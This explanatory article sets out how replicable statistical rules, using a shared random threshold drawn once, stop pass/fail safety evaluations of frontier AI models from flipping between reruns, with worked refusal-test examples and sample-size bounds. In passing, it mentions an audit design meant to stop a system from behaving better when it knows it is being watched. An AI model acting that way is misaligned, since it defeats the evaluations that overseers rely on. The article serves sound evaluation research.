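# Can shared random thresholds keep pass/fail safety tests of frontier AI models from flipping on a rerun?

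## Why a pass/fail verdict flips, and what a replicable rule promises

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, test them for dangerous behaviour and abilities before release. Many of these tests end in a pass/fail verdict, and a release or an extra safeguard depends on it. A gate is a rule that turns test results into such a verdict. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that published claims that a model sits below some threshold of concern increasingly shape deployment, governance and public trust.

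A safety test can pass a model today and fail it tomorrow even though nobody has changed the model. Theoretical computer scientists have studied rules that avoid this since 2022, when *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues) defined algorithms, now called "replicable", that very probably return the same output on fresh data. For a pass/fail question, the usual method is to draw a threshold at random once and compare the measured result with that same threshold in every run.

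### Two runs of one gate

Suppose a gate sends a model 1,000 requests for help with something harmful. A grader, usually another language model, marks each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and the model fails if more than 5% are unacceptable. On the first run, the grader finds 46 unacceptable responses, or 4.6%, so the model passes. A second team then repeats the test on the same model with 1,000 fresh requests from the same source. This time the grader finds 54 unacceptable responses, or 5.4%, so the model fails.

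Neither team made a mistake. Each request is a test item, and each team's measured rate is the share of its items on which the model failed. The model's true rate, p, is the failure rate a team would find if it kept drawing items in the same way forever. The standard error, σ, is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate, and it equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent items. If p is 5% and n is 1,000, σ is 0.69 percentage points, so measured rates of 4.6% and 5.4% are both ordinary results.

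When two runs of the same gate on the same model give opposite verdicts, the verdict has flipped. If one run fails the model with probability a, the first run fails it and the second passes it with probability a(1 − a), and the reverse order is equally likely. Two independent runs therefore disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). This is zero when the verdict is certain and peaks at one half when a is one half. For the gate above, the binomial distribution gives these values:

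| True rate | Chance that one run fails the model | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 20% | 32% |
| 5% | 46% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 73% | 39% |
| 6% | 90% | 18% |
| 7% | 99% | 1% |

Unstable verdicts also occur in real evaluations. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reran one fixed honesty test ten times on each of four scenarios and counted a scenario as stable if the same outcome came up at least eight times. Three of the four were unstable, though ten runs can detect only large differences. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, found that judging each prompt from a single response misclassifies 7.6% of them. It warns that evaluators who use different random seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

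These figures describe single scenarios and prompts, but a gate combines many of them, so changes in opposite directions largely cancel. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of prompt-level outcomes changed on a rerun that altered nothing, yet the aggregate score stayed stable. That measurement covers only one benchmark, one pair of models and one family of graders, but it is a reason not to infer a gate's flip rate from the flip rate of its items. How often a gate's verdict flips depends on how many standard errors separate the true rate from the threshold.

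Whether an individual grader's verdict flips also depends on its distance from the cut-off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a grader five times over the same material. The grader gives a probability that a response meets a criterion, with a cut-off at 0.5. Every verdict that changed was for a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of the cut-off.

### Why no fixed threshold escapes

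Suppose the developer decides that a model must pass if its true rate is 3% (p0) or less and must fail if its true rate is 7% (q0) or more. Either verdict is acceptable in the ambiguous band between these rates. The gate in the table works well at both ends of the band, failing a model almost never at p0 and about 99% of the time at q0.

That chance is a sum of terms of the form C(1000, j) pʲ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ, one for each count j above 50. The sum is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous. It rises from near 0 to near 1 as p increases, so it must equal one half at some point, which happens at a true rate of about 5.07%. For a model at that rate, two runs of the gate agree only half the time.

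A more cautious threshold only moves the failure rate at which verdicts flip most often. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certifying an AI deployment only if an exact upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5%, 1,000 trials and a certification level of 5%, such a rule allows at most 38 failures. A deployment with a true failure rate of 5% or more is then certified at most one time in twenty. But the chance of certification falls smoothly as the true rate rises, and it crosses one half at about 3.9%. A deployment at that rate meets the regulator's standard, yet two audits of it will disagree half the time.

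Taking the majority of three runs does not help either. If one run fails the model with probability a, the majority fails it with probability 3a² − 2a³, which is also one half when a is one half. Adding a third verdict, such as "inconclusive", replaces one border with two, and a model can be on either.

Adding test items makes verdicts less likely to flip, but the improvement is slow. With 1,000 items, two runs disagree more than one time in five for true rates across a range about 1.7 percentage points wide. With 100,000 items, a hundred times as many, the range is about 0.17 points wide, or a tenth as wide, and there is still a true rate at which pass and fail are equally likely. A developer who knew that the model's true rate was far from that point could ignore the problem, but would have little need for the test.

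Impagliazzo and colleagues proved the point for every possible rule, not only for thresholds. Once the rule's random choices are fixed, it has some chance aⱼ of failing a model with j bad responses out of m. The overall chance of failing is the sum of aⱼ C(m, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ over all j, which is again a polynomial in p and crosses one half somewhere in the band. They then bounded how steeply it can cross for rates around one half, and the same calculation at any rate p gives a slope of at most 1/σ. So the chance of failing stays between one third and two thirds over a stretch of true rates at least about a third of a standard error wide. For any model in that stretch, two runs disagree with probability above 4/9.

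A rule with fixed choices must have some range of true scores where the verdict is likely to flip on a rerun. The only remaining option is to choose the location of that range at random, so that it seldom includes the true score of the model being tested.

### The 2022 definition

In symbols, a rule A is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(s₁; r) = A(s₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here s₁ and s₂ are two independent samples from the same source, and r is the rule's random choices, which are identical in both runs. The probability is over both samples and r. For a gate with ρ = 0.05, two teams that share r and test the same model on separate sets of fresh items reach the same verdict at least 95% of the time.

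The inequality must hold for every source of data, as *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) states. If a gate marks independent items as good or bad, its verdict depends on the source only through the true rate p, so the inequality must hold at every value of p. The fixed gate in the table would easily meet the inequality if it had to hold only at 3% and 7%, the two rates for which the developer has a firm opinion. It fails in the middle of that range, where the developer has declared either verdict acceptable and an ordinary accuracy guarantee sets no requirement.

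Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* that stability and accuracy are separate demands. A gate that passes every model, for example, is perfectly replicable but useless. A sensible gate therefore needs a second guarantee besides ρ, a small probability δ of a wrong verdict when the true rate lies outside the ambiguous band. Inside the band, replicability requires only that the two teams reach the same verdict, whether pass or fail.

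The figure ρ is also an average over draws of r, and some draws are worse than others. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that if a rule is ρ-replicable with ρ at 0.01, then for any given model, at least 90% of the possible draws each give one verdict at least 90% of the time. An unlucky draw can still put the bad stretch on top of the model, and then reruns with the same r will flip as often as they would under a fixed threshold.

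### Why the random choices must be shared

If two teams test a model whose true rate is 5%, each might draw its own threshold uniformly between 4% and 6%. Even with unlimited test items, so that both teams measure exactly 5%, each fails the model with probability one half, because half of all thresholds lie below 5%. The two teams therefore disagree half the time. If they use one common threshold, they agree unless it is exactly 5%.

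In general, let a(r) be the chance that a run fails the model when the random choices come out as r. With shared choices, the flip probability is the average of 2a(r)(1 − a(r)). With private choices, it is 2ā(1 − ā), where ā is the average of a(r). The second probability is larger by twice the variance of a(r), so two runs never agree more often with private choices than with shared ones, and they usually agree less often. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove the same for rules with any number of possible outputs.

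Letting each run make its own private random choices doesn't stop the verdict from flipping either. Averaged over those choices, the chance of failing still moves continuously from near 0 to near 1 across the band, so it crosses one half. Any gate that is accurate at both ends of the band and shares nothing between runs therefore has some true rate at which it is equally likely to pass or fail the model.

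*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) shows that basic tasks such as estimating a mean don't need shared randomness if results only have to agree approximately, although some learning tasks provably still need it. Two teams that report 4.9% and 5.1% agree well enough for most purposes, but pass/fail verdicts can't approximately agree.

Replicability resembles the familiar advice to fix a program's random seed, and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi et al., 2024) describes the shared random string r as a model of the seed in practice. But an engineer who fixes the seed usually also keeps the same test items, and may fix the model's sampling as well. The second run then reuses the first run's random draws, so agreement between the runs doesn't show what would have happened with fresh items. Replicability holds only r constant and requires agreement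 on new items and newly sampled responses. Sharing a seed also does nothing for a gate with a fixed threshold, because that gate makes no random choice.

Fixed settings do not always make an experiment repeat exactly. In *The Instability of Safety*, setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, cut the flip rate from 19.4% to 7.8%. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-built websites, applies a deterministic rule to evidence that a live browser collects. When fifteen cases were each replayed three times at temperature zero, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.093, against a target of 0.05, but the pass/fail verdict stayed the same in all fifteen. *ProductWebBench* lists the gate-flip rate on fixed websites as an experiment still to run.

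Two runs that start from the same seed can still use different random bits in later steps if an early step uses a different number of bits in each run. Impagliazzo and colleagues encountered this problem while designing a learning algorithm with several random steps. A gate whose program first samples test items and then draws the threshold from the same stream could draw a different threshold in each run. Teams that share the threshold itself avoid this problem.

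### Where the idea comes from

The definition of replicability has several precursors. In 2011 Gat and Goldwasser introduced pseudodeterministic algorithms, which make random choices but almost always return the same answer to the same input. Replicability requires the same answer even when the input is a fresh sample. In 2020 Bun, Livni and Moran introduced global stability, which requires one particular output to recur across fresh samples with noticeable probability. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi generalised it in 2021 to pseudo-global stability, where the recurring output may depend on a shared random string. Impagliazzo and colleagues independently arrived at an essentially equivalent notion in 2022. Bun and colleagues recall that the earlier variants served purely technical purposes in privacy research, whereas the 2022 paper was motivated by the failure of published scientific findings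 to hold up on new data.

The 2022 paper called its algorithms "reproducible". The term was later changed to "replicable" because "reproducible" clashed with the usage of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal to use replicable rules for AI safety gates. Recent work on gates addresses related questions. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, asks how many tests in a suite a model should have to pass, and includes each test's sampling noise in its error rates. That is reasonable for assessing the reliability of a release policy, but the error rates don't show how often a verdict flips on a rerun. A test that wrongly fails 5% of good models might fail the same 5% every time, so that reruns never disagree, or it might fail every good model 5% of the time, so that nearly one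 pair of reruns in ten disagrees.

Some proposals for auditing AI already use shared or committed randomness to select the evidence. In deVadoss's scheme, the auditor commits in advance to a secret random subset of real traffic and reveals it afterwards, so that the system cannot behave better when watched. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols that let an auditor check a developer's claims efficiently. It suggests that a public, hard-to-guess value such as a lottery result could fix the random input that generates the test data. The protocols also leave a gap between claims the auditor must accept and those the auditor must reject, much like the ambiguous band.

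Most research on replicability has been in machine learning theory. Recent examples are *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), on a classic family of logical functions, and *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The branch closest to a safety gate is hypothesis testing, which Impagliazzo and colleagues left as an open direction and Aamand and colleagues took up. Its simplest case is the coin problem, which is to decide from a limited number of tosses whether a coin's bias lies below one value or above another. The gate with 1,000 requests is the same problem, with a bad response in place of heads.

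## A refusal test with a random threshold, worked through

A refusal test measures how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. Suppose a developer decides that a model must pass if it answers at most 2% of harmful requests and must fail if it answers 4% or more, leaving an ambiguous band between the two. The model's true rate is 3%, but the developer does not know this. Each run of the test sends 2,000 fresh, independent prompts from one source, and a grader marks every response.

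The simplest gate fails the model if the measured rate is above 3%. With 2,000 prompts, it gives the right verdict about 99.9% of the time if the true rate is 2% and about 99% of the time if it is 4%, which is accurate enough by the usual standard. But if the true rate is 3%, the model fails about as often as it passes, so two runs disagree 50% of the time.

### The rule

The replicable version changes only the threshold. Before the first run, the developer draws a threshold r uniformly at random between 2.5% and 3.5% and publishes it. Everyone who runs the test uses this same r, and the model fails if its measured rate is above r and passes otherwise. The width of the threshold range, w, is one percentage point.

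An ordinary test puts its threshold at the midpoint of the band between p0 and q0. The replicable test puts it at p0 + u(q0 − p0), where u is a random number between ¼ and ¾. Aamand and colleagues describe this as the common method behind many replicable tests. With p0 at 2% and q0 at 4%, the threshold falls in the middle half of the band, from 2.5% to 3.5%.

Suppose the draw gives r = 2.81%. One team finds 63 bad responses to its 2,000 prompts, a measured rate of 3.15%, and another finds 58, or 2.90%. Both rates are above 2.81%, so both teams fail the model. With a threshold of 3% they would have disagreed.

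The random threshold does not always help. If r had been 3.05%, these two teams would still have disagreed. Two runs disagree only if r falls between their measured rates. These rates are 0.25 points apart, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range one point wide, so the teams would disagree on a quarter of possible draws. Because the developer draws r without looking at either sample, r does not tend to land near the model's true rate.

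### From the gap between two runs to a flip chance

Call the two measured rates X₁ and X₂. If both lie inside the threshold range, the chance that r separates them is

|X₁ − X₂| / w.

The flip chance is the average of this quantity over all pairs of runs. With thousands of prompts, each measured rate is close to normally distributed around the true rate, with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent measured rates is then also close to normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, ignoring its sign, is s√(2/π). Putting σ√2 in place of s gives an average gap of 2σ/√π, so

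flip chance ≈ 2σ / (w√π) ≈ 1.13σ/w.

For the model at 3%, σ is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2000), or 0.38 points, and the formula gives a 43% chance of a flip. The actual chance is about 37%. The formula is accurate only when σ is much smaller than w, and here the ends of the threshold range are just 1.3 standard errors from the true rate, so nearly one in five measured rates falls outside it. The threshold is always inside the range, so any part of the gap between two runs that lies outside it can't flip the result.

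With 2,000 prompts, then, the random threshold lowers the flip chance only from 50% to 37%. (Even that is an average over draws of r, which runs from under 20% when r lands at an end of its range to 50% when it lands on 3%.) To get a stable verdict, the developer also has to shrink σ. Since σ is √(p(1 − p)/n), the number of prompts that gives a flip chance f is

n ≈ 4p(1 − p) / (πf²w²).

For a true rate of 3% and a threshold range of one point, the results are:

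| Prompts per run | σ, in points | Flip chance, threshold fixed at 3% | Flip chance, random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 50% | 19% |
| 37,000 | 0.089 | 50% | 10% |
| 148,000 | 0.044 | 50% | 5% |
| 3.7 million | 0.0089 | 50% | 1% |

For this model, running more prompts makes a flip less likely only with the random threshold, and halving the chance of a flip takes four times as many prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 74 times as many prompts as the fixed threshold needs to distinguish 2% from 4%, and every team that repeats the test has to run that many again.

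The figure of 148,000 prompts applies to a model whose true rate is exactly 3%. Replicability has to hold at every true rate, and σ grows with the true rate. With 148,000 prompts, the verdict on a model at 3.4% flips about 5.3% of the time. The developer needs about 166,000 prompts to keep the chance of a flip at 5% or less across the whole band.

Aamand and colleagues reach a bound of the same form by comparing each run with the true rate instead of with the other run. For a given r, they define the correct verdict as fail if the true rate is above r and pass otherwise, even inside the ambiguous band. A run's verdict is wrong only if r falls between its measured rate and the true rate. For normal errors, the average distance between these rates is 0.80σ, so each verdict is wrong with probability 0.80σ/w. Doubling this gives an upper limit of 1.60σ/w on the chance of a flip. The true chance,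 1.13σ/w, is lower because two wrong verdicts still match.

Their proof uses only Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean given its standard deviation, so it does not assume normal errors. The rule therefore works for many other test statistics besides a simple failure rate. Earlier designs repeated the whole measurement several times and compared the median with the threshold, but the proof shows that a single comparison is enough to make the verdict stable.

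### The instability spreads out but does not disappear

The table shows the worst case for the fixed threshold, because the true rate exactly equals the threshold, which would not be so for most models. With 148,000 prompts, a gate fixed at 3% flips more than 5% of the time only if the true rate is within about 0.09 percentage points of 3%. For a model with a true rate of 2.8%, the fixed gate almost never flips, while the gate with the random threshold flips nearly 5% of the time.

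The two gates have the same total instability, measured as the area under a graph of flip chance against true rate. For the fixed gate, the graph is a narrow spike that peaks at 50%, and the area under it is about 1.13σ. The random threshold moves that spike to a random place, and averaging over all the places gives a low plateau about one point wide and 1.13σ/w high. The area is again about 1.13σ, apart from small changes in σ across the band. A developer who thought every true rate in the band was equally likely would therefore expect the two gates to flip equally often on average.

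The random threshold therefore gives a guarantee that holds for every model, including one whose verdict would be likely to flip under a fixed threshold, but it does not make verdicts more stable for a typical model. The guarantee is most useful when models are likely to be near the cut-off, for example because a developer keeps adjusting a model until it just passes. Publishing r removes the protection against this if the developer can still adjust the model after the draw.

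### Why r keeps away from the ends of the band

The developer could draw r from the whole band, from 2% to 4%. That would double w and halve the flip chance without more prompts. But r could then be 3.99%, and a model with a true rate of 4%, which must fail, would pass almost half the time. With 2,000 prompts, that model would pass 8.7% of the time averaged over all draws, compared with about 2.6% if r stays in the middle half of the band.

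Adding prompts fixes this problem only slowly if r can come right up to the end of the band. The chance of wrongly passing a model at 4% is then about 0.40σ/w, which shrinks only in proportion to σ and takes about 153,000 prompts to fall to 1%. If there is a gap between r and the end of the band, the verdict is wrong only if the measured rate crosses that gap, which is very unlikely once the gap is several standard errors wide. With r in the middle half of the band, 4,000 prompts bring the average error below 1%.

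This matches the remark by Aamand and colleagues that a random threshold can be as accurate as a fixed one if the tester doubles the sample. But their remark is about overall error, and the error is larger when the draw of r is unlucky. If r is 3.5%, a model at 4% passes about 14% of the time with 2,000 prompts, and reducing that to 1% takes roughly 8,000. A developer who wants 99% accuracy for every possible r needs about four times the sample of the fixed gate.

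The full algorithm of Aamand and colleagues handles accuracy in a separate step, which splits the sample into batches and takes the median of the batch results. In the refusal test, it would pass the model immediately if the median were below 2.25% and fail it immediately if the median were above 3.75%. Otherwise, it would compare the overall measured rate with r. The median is very rarely off by more than 0.25 points, so an immediate pass almost always means that the true rate is below 2.5%, and an immediate fail that it is above 3.5%. Every r in the middle half gives the same verdict on such models, so the shortcut doesn't create new disagreements.

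The middle half is a convenient range for r, but a large sample allows a wider one. With 148,000 prompts, the half-point gap between 3.5% and 4% is nearly ten standard errors, far more than accuracy requires. If the developer draws r between 2.2% and 3.8% instead, w is 1.6 points, and the developer needs only about 58,000 prompts for a 5% flip chance at a true rate of 3%. The remaining gap of 0.2 points is still about 2.5 standard errors for a model at 4%, so the verdict on that model is right more than 99% of the time for any r in the range.

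The algorithm for the coin problem in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) draws the threshold from nearly the whole band, leaving a gap of only ρ/16 of the band's width at each end. For the refusal test with ρ at 5%, that gap is about 0.006 percentage points, so r could be almost anywhere between 2% and 4%. Such a thin gap is safe only because the algorithm can keep sampling until its estimate is accurate to a quarter of the gap. Widening the threshold range from the middle half to the whole band would at most double w, which would cut the number of prompts to a quarter, or about 37,000 for a 5% flip chance.

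### A wider band is cheaper and vaguer

The developer can also widen the band itself. The number of prompts depends on 1/w², so doubling the band cuts it to a quarter. If r always comes from the middle half and the true rate is 3%, the cost is:

| Must pass at or below | Must fail at or above | Range of r | Prompts for a 5% flip chance | Prompts for a 1% flip chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.75% to 3.25% | 593,000 | 14.8 million |
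| 2% | 4% | 2.5% to 3.5% | 148,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1% | 5% | 2% to 4% | 37,000 | 926,000 |

The wider band needs fewer prompts because its verdict guarantees less about the model's true rate. With the band from 2% to 4% and 148,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of 3.8% is practically certain to fail, because the threshold r is never above 3.5%. With the band from 1% to 5%, r is above 3.8% in one draw out of ten, and the model then usually passes. A model with a true rate of 2.2% is practically certain to pass under the narrower band, but under the wider band r is below 2.2% in one draw out of ten, and the model then usually fails.

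Both outcomes follow the developer's rules, but the developer has to be willing to accept either one. A developer who chooses a band from 1% to 5% to save prompts, but would object to releasing a model at 3.8%, has chosen the wrong band. The developer can calculate how many prompts each width requires, but how bad a model may be and still pass is a judgement about safety.

A developer who refuses to raise the upper limit of 4% can widen the band by lowering the other end from 2% to 1%. The middle half then runs from 1.75% to 3.25%, w is 1.5 points, and a 5% flip chance for the model at 3% takes about 66,000 prompts. Models with a true rate of 4% or more are no more likely to pass than before, but good models are more likely to fail. A model at 2%, for example, was previously certain to pass and now fails in about one draw out of six.

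### Rounding to a random grid

In their 2022 paper, Impagliazzo and colleagues started with a slightly different task, reporting a number instead of a verdict. Two teams that measure 2.90% and 3.15% have produced different outputs. Ordinary rounding does not solve this, because every rounding boundary acts like a fixed threshold. If the true rate is near one, some runs will round up and others down.

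They round each measured rate to a grid and shift the whole grid by a random amount that all runs share. Suppose the grid lines are one percentage point apart and the shift is 0.3 points, so the lines lie at 0.3%, 1.3%, 2.3%, 3.3% and so on. Each team reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its measured rate. Both 2.90% and 3.15% lie between 2.3% and 3.3%, so both teams report 2.8%. If the shift were 0.05 points, a grid line at 3.05% would separate the two rates, and the teams would report 2.55% and 3.55%.

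*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) gives two relevant properties of rounding. Rounding moves a number by at most half the grid spacing. If two numbers are less than one spacing apart, it sends them to different midpoints with probability equal to their difference divided by the spacing. This is the same formula as |X₁ − X₂|/w in the refusal test, with the grid spacing in place of the threshold range.

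Using the random threshold is equivalent to rounding on this grid and then applying a fixed cut-off. Suppose the developer rounds the measured rate to a grid with one-point spacing and fails the model if the rounded rate is above 3%. Whatever the shift, exactly one grid line falls between 2.5% and 3.5%. Measured rates just below that line round to a midpoint under 3% and pass, while those just above it round to a midpoint over 3% and fail, so the line acts as the threshold. Because the shift is uniform, the line's position is uniformly distributed over the range. For example, a shift of 0.3 points puts the line at 3.3%, which gives the same verdicts as r = 3.3%.

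A verdict is a little easier to repeat than a rounded number. Two rounded rates differ if any grid line falls between the measurements, but two verdicts differ only if the measurements fall on opposite sides of the grid line located between 2.5% and 3.5%. For the model at 3% with 2,000 prompts, the rounded rates differ about 42% of the time and the verdicts about 37%. In the same paper, Impagliazzo and colleagues also used a random cut-off directly, in an algorithm that lists every item making up at least a given share of the data, so that an item's share is unlikely to lie right on the cut-off.

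The guarantee in their proof requires about 65 million prompts for a grid spacing of one point and a 5% chance of different outputs, even with its error setting at the most favourable value. That is more than 400 times the 148,000 prompts calculated above. Part of the difference arises because the proof must hold for every possible true rate, and a rate near 50% has almost nine times the variance of a rate of 3%. The proof also allows for the largest gap that is at all likely between two runs, while the flip chance depends on the average gap. Eaton and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments with reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They rounded large tables of learned numbers in this way and got consistent results with far fewer samples than their theory required. A developer planning a gate should therefore compute or simulate the flip chance rather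 than copy constants from a proof.

### Why a cleverer rule would not do better

Aamand and colleagues proved that using the shared randomness in a more complicated way than as a threshold cannot help. They show how to turn any replicable pass/fail test into one that computes a single number from the data and compares it with a random threshold, without using more samples or losing accuracy or replicability.

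The conversion uses the data from one run to compute the share of all possible random choices under which the original rule would fail the model. In the refusal test, a measured rate of 2.90% fails under every r below 2.90%. Those values make up 40% of the range, so the share is 0.40. For a measured rate of 3.15%, the share is 0.65. The new rule draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and fails the model if the share is above that number.

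The new rule fails each data set exactly as often as the old one, so it is just as accurate, and it flips no more often. If an old rule fails one data set for 40% of its random choices and another for 65%, then at least 25% of those choices must give the two data sets different results, however the rule works. The single threshold separates them in exactly 25% of draws, the minimum possible. The developer still has to choose which number to compute from the responses and how many prompts to use.

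## How many test items any stable verdict needs

With a random threshold, the refusal test needed 148,000 prompts per run to bring its chance of flipping down to 5%. Theorists have almost completely settled whether a better rule could use fewer prompts, because every gate built on a failure rate is an instance of the coin problem, one of the first problems studied in replicability research.

### The coin problem

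The coin problem is to decide whether a coin's chance of heads is at most p0 or at least q0, with an error probability of at most δ. If a gate's test items are independent draws from one source, the gate is the same problem, with each item as a toss and each bad response as heads. Near-copies of one prompt carry less information than independent tosses, so a gate that uses them needs more items than the bounds below give.

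Hopkins and colleagues show that ordinary significance testing is equivalent to the coin problem. Suppose a scientist repeats an experiment many times and computes a p-value each time. If there is no effect, 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05. If there is an effect, a larger share does, for example 80%. Counting each p-value below 0.05 as heads gives a coin problem with p0 at 5% and q0 at 80%.

The coin problem can also help stabilise tests whose result is not a simple rate. Suppose a gate combines several scores in a complicated way, and fails acceptable models at most one time in three and unacceptable ones at least two times in three. Each complete run of the gate is then like a coin toss. A team can run the gate many times and compare the share of "fail" verdicts with a random threshold between 1/3 and 2/3. By the formula for the refusal test, keeping the chance of a flipped verdict to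 5% takes about 1,150 complete runs. The method needs so many runs because it uses only the verdict from each one and discards how close the result was.

### The bounds from 2022 to 2025

For coins that are close to fair, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a ρ-replicable rule needs on the order of 1/((q0 − p0)²ρ²) tosses, and that this many is enough if δ is a fixed constant. Without replicability, a rule needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/(q0 − p0)² tosses. Replicability therefore multiplies the number of tosses by about 1/ρ², which is 400 when ρ is 5%.

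Safety gates usually involve rates far below one half, where early results left a gap between the lower and upper bounds. The best lower bound had an extra factor of p0, so it was 50 times smaller than the upper bound for a band that starts at 2%. Hopkins and colleagues closed the gap by proving that the right factor is q0. A low rate is easier to measure than a rate near one half because the variance of a single item, p(1 − p), is at most q0 anywhere in the band. Hopkins and colleagues also showed that a rule that can stop early needs far fewer items on average, with ρ replacing ρ² in the formula.

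In both of these results, the accuracy term multiplies the stability term. Aamand and colleagues separated the two, so that the terms add instead. In the table, g is the width of the ambiguous band, q0 − p0, and each formula is applied to the gate from 2% to 4% with ρ at 5% and δ at 1%. The formulas omit constant factors, so the last two columns are useful only for comparing the formulas with one another.

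| Year | Worst case | Average | Worst case, 2% to 4% gate | Average, 2% to 4% gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ln(1/δ) / (g²ρ²) | – | 4.6 million | – |
| 2024 | q0 ln(1/δ) / (g²ρ²) | q0 ln(1/δ) / (g²ρ) | 184,000 | 9,200 |
| 2025 | q0/(g²ρ²) + q0 ln(1/δ)/g² | q0/(g²ρ) + q0 ln(1/δ)/g² | 40,500 | 2,500 |

Under the 2025 worst-case formula, greater accuracy requires few extra items. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million triples the 2024 figure but adds only about 900 items to the 2025 one. The 2025 formulas match lower bounds that Hopkins and colleagues and earlier work on ordinary coin testing had established, so only the constant factors can still be improved.

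Earlier proofs needed the extra logarithm because they required the measured rate to be accurate to within a fraction ρ of the band in nearly every run. Aamand and colleagues instead group the possible draws of r by their distance from the true rate. Halving the distance makes r half as likely to fall that close, but quadruples Chebyshev's bound on the chance that the measured rate is off by that much. The bound on each group's contribution to the chance of a wrong verdict therefore doubles with each halving, until the distance is about ρ times the width of the band. Closer draws are too rare to add much. The largest contribution dominates the sum and is of order ρ.

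### An algorithm that stops early

A large sample is wasteful if r happens to fall far from the true rate. If r is 2.1% and the true rate is 3.5%, a few thousand items settle the verdict. The algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues takes advantage of this:

1. Before the first run, draw r at random from nearly the whole band and share it.
2. Run a batch of items that is large enough for the measured rate to be very probably within a margin of the true rate. In the first round the margin is one eighth of the band's width.
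3. Fail the model if the measured rate is more than two margins above r, and pass it if the measured rate is more than two margins below r.
4. Otherwise halve the margin, which takes about four times as many items, and repeat the comparison on a fresh batch.
5. If the last round is still unclear, pass the model.

The algorithm's properties would be the same if an unclear last round meant "fail", which a safety team might prefer.

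Two runs can stop in different rounds and still agree. A run stops only when its measured rate is two margins away from r, and the measured rate is very probably within one margin of the true rate. When it is, the true rate is on the same side of r as the measured rate, regardless of the round in which the run stops. Two runs are likely to disagree only if r falls within about three of the final, tiny margins of the true rate. Hopkins and colleagues set the number of rounds so that this happens in at most ρ/10 of all draws of r.

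The average cost follows from a short integral. If r is at distance x from the true rate, the standard error has to be smaller than x, which takes about q0/x² items. Since r is uniform, x is roughly uniform too, and the algorithm gives up on distances below ρg. The average is therefore about

(1/g) ∫ q0/x² dx from ρg to g = (q0/g²)(1/ρ − 1).

When ρ is 5%, the last factor is 19, while the corresponding factor for a fixed sample is 1/ρ², or 400. A run with half the x needs four times as many test items but is half as likely, so the rare thresholds drawn close to the true rate account for most of the average.

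### The published constants on a real gate

For the gate from 2% to 4% with ρ at 5%, the algorithm has 4 + log₂(20) rounds, or 9 after rounding up. It sets δ to at most ρ/4, which is 1.25%. A round with margin ε uses (3q0/ε²) ln(18/δ) items, where 18 is twice the number of rounds. The first margin is 0.25 percentage points, so the first round needs

(3 × 0.04 / 0.0025²) × ln(1440) = 19,200 × 7.27 ≈ 140,000 items.

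That is nearly as many as the whole refusal test, which needed 148,000 for a flip chance of 5%. Later rounds are much larger:

| Round | Fresh items | Stops if the measured rate is further from r than | Chance that a model at 3% gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 0.5 points | 100% |
| 2 | 560,000 | 0.25 points | 50% |
| 3 | 2.2 million | 0.125 points | 25% |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 0.063 points | 13% |
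| 9 | 9.2 billion | 0.002 points | 0.4% |

A model at 3% would need about 72 million items on average. But these constants also make the verdict far more stable than the developer asked for. In the last round, the standard error is about 0.0002 points and the flip chance is roughly 0.01% instead of 5%. A single fixed sample would need about 9.2 billion items to reach the same flip chance, so early stopping cuts the number of items by a factor of more than 100. Even so, no developer would run that many items to get this much stability.

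The 2025 version of the algorithm scales better but does not solve this problem. With δ at 1%, its opening accuracy check alone takes 37 batches of 25,600 items, or about 950,000 items. Aamand and colleagues do improve the rounds that follow, repeating the measurement many times in the early rounds and only a few times in the last. A run reaches the last round so rarely that a moderate chance of error there does little harm.

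A developer can make early stopping practical by choosing constants that suit the specific test. In the refusal test, the threshold r lies between 2.5% and 3.5%. Suppose each team pauses after 37,000 of its 148,000 prompts and stops if the measured rate is more than 0.25 points from r. For a model at 3%, half of all draws of r let the team stop early, so the average falls to about 92,500 prompts. The 0.25-point gap is nearly three standard errors at the pause, so stopping gives a different verdict from the full sample in fewer than one run in 10,000, and the flip chance stays at 5%. A team that continues can count its first 37,000 prompts toward the total, since the argument for early stopping doesn't depend on fresh batches.

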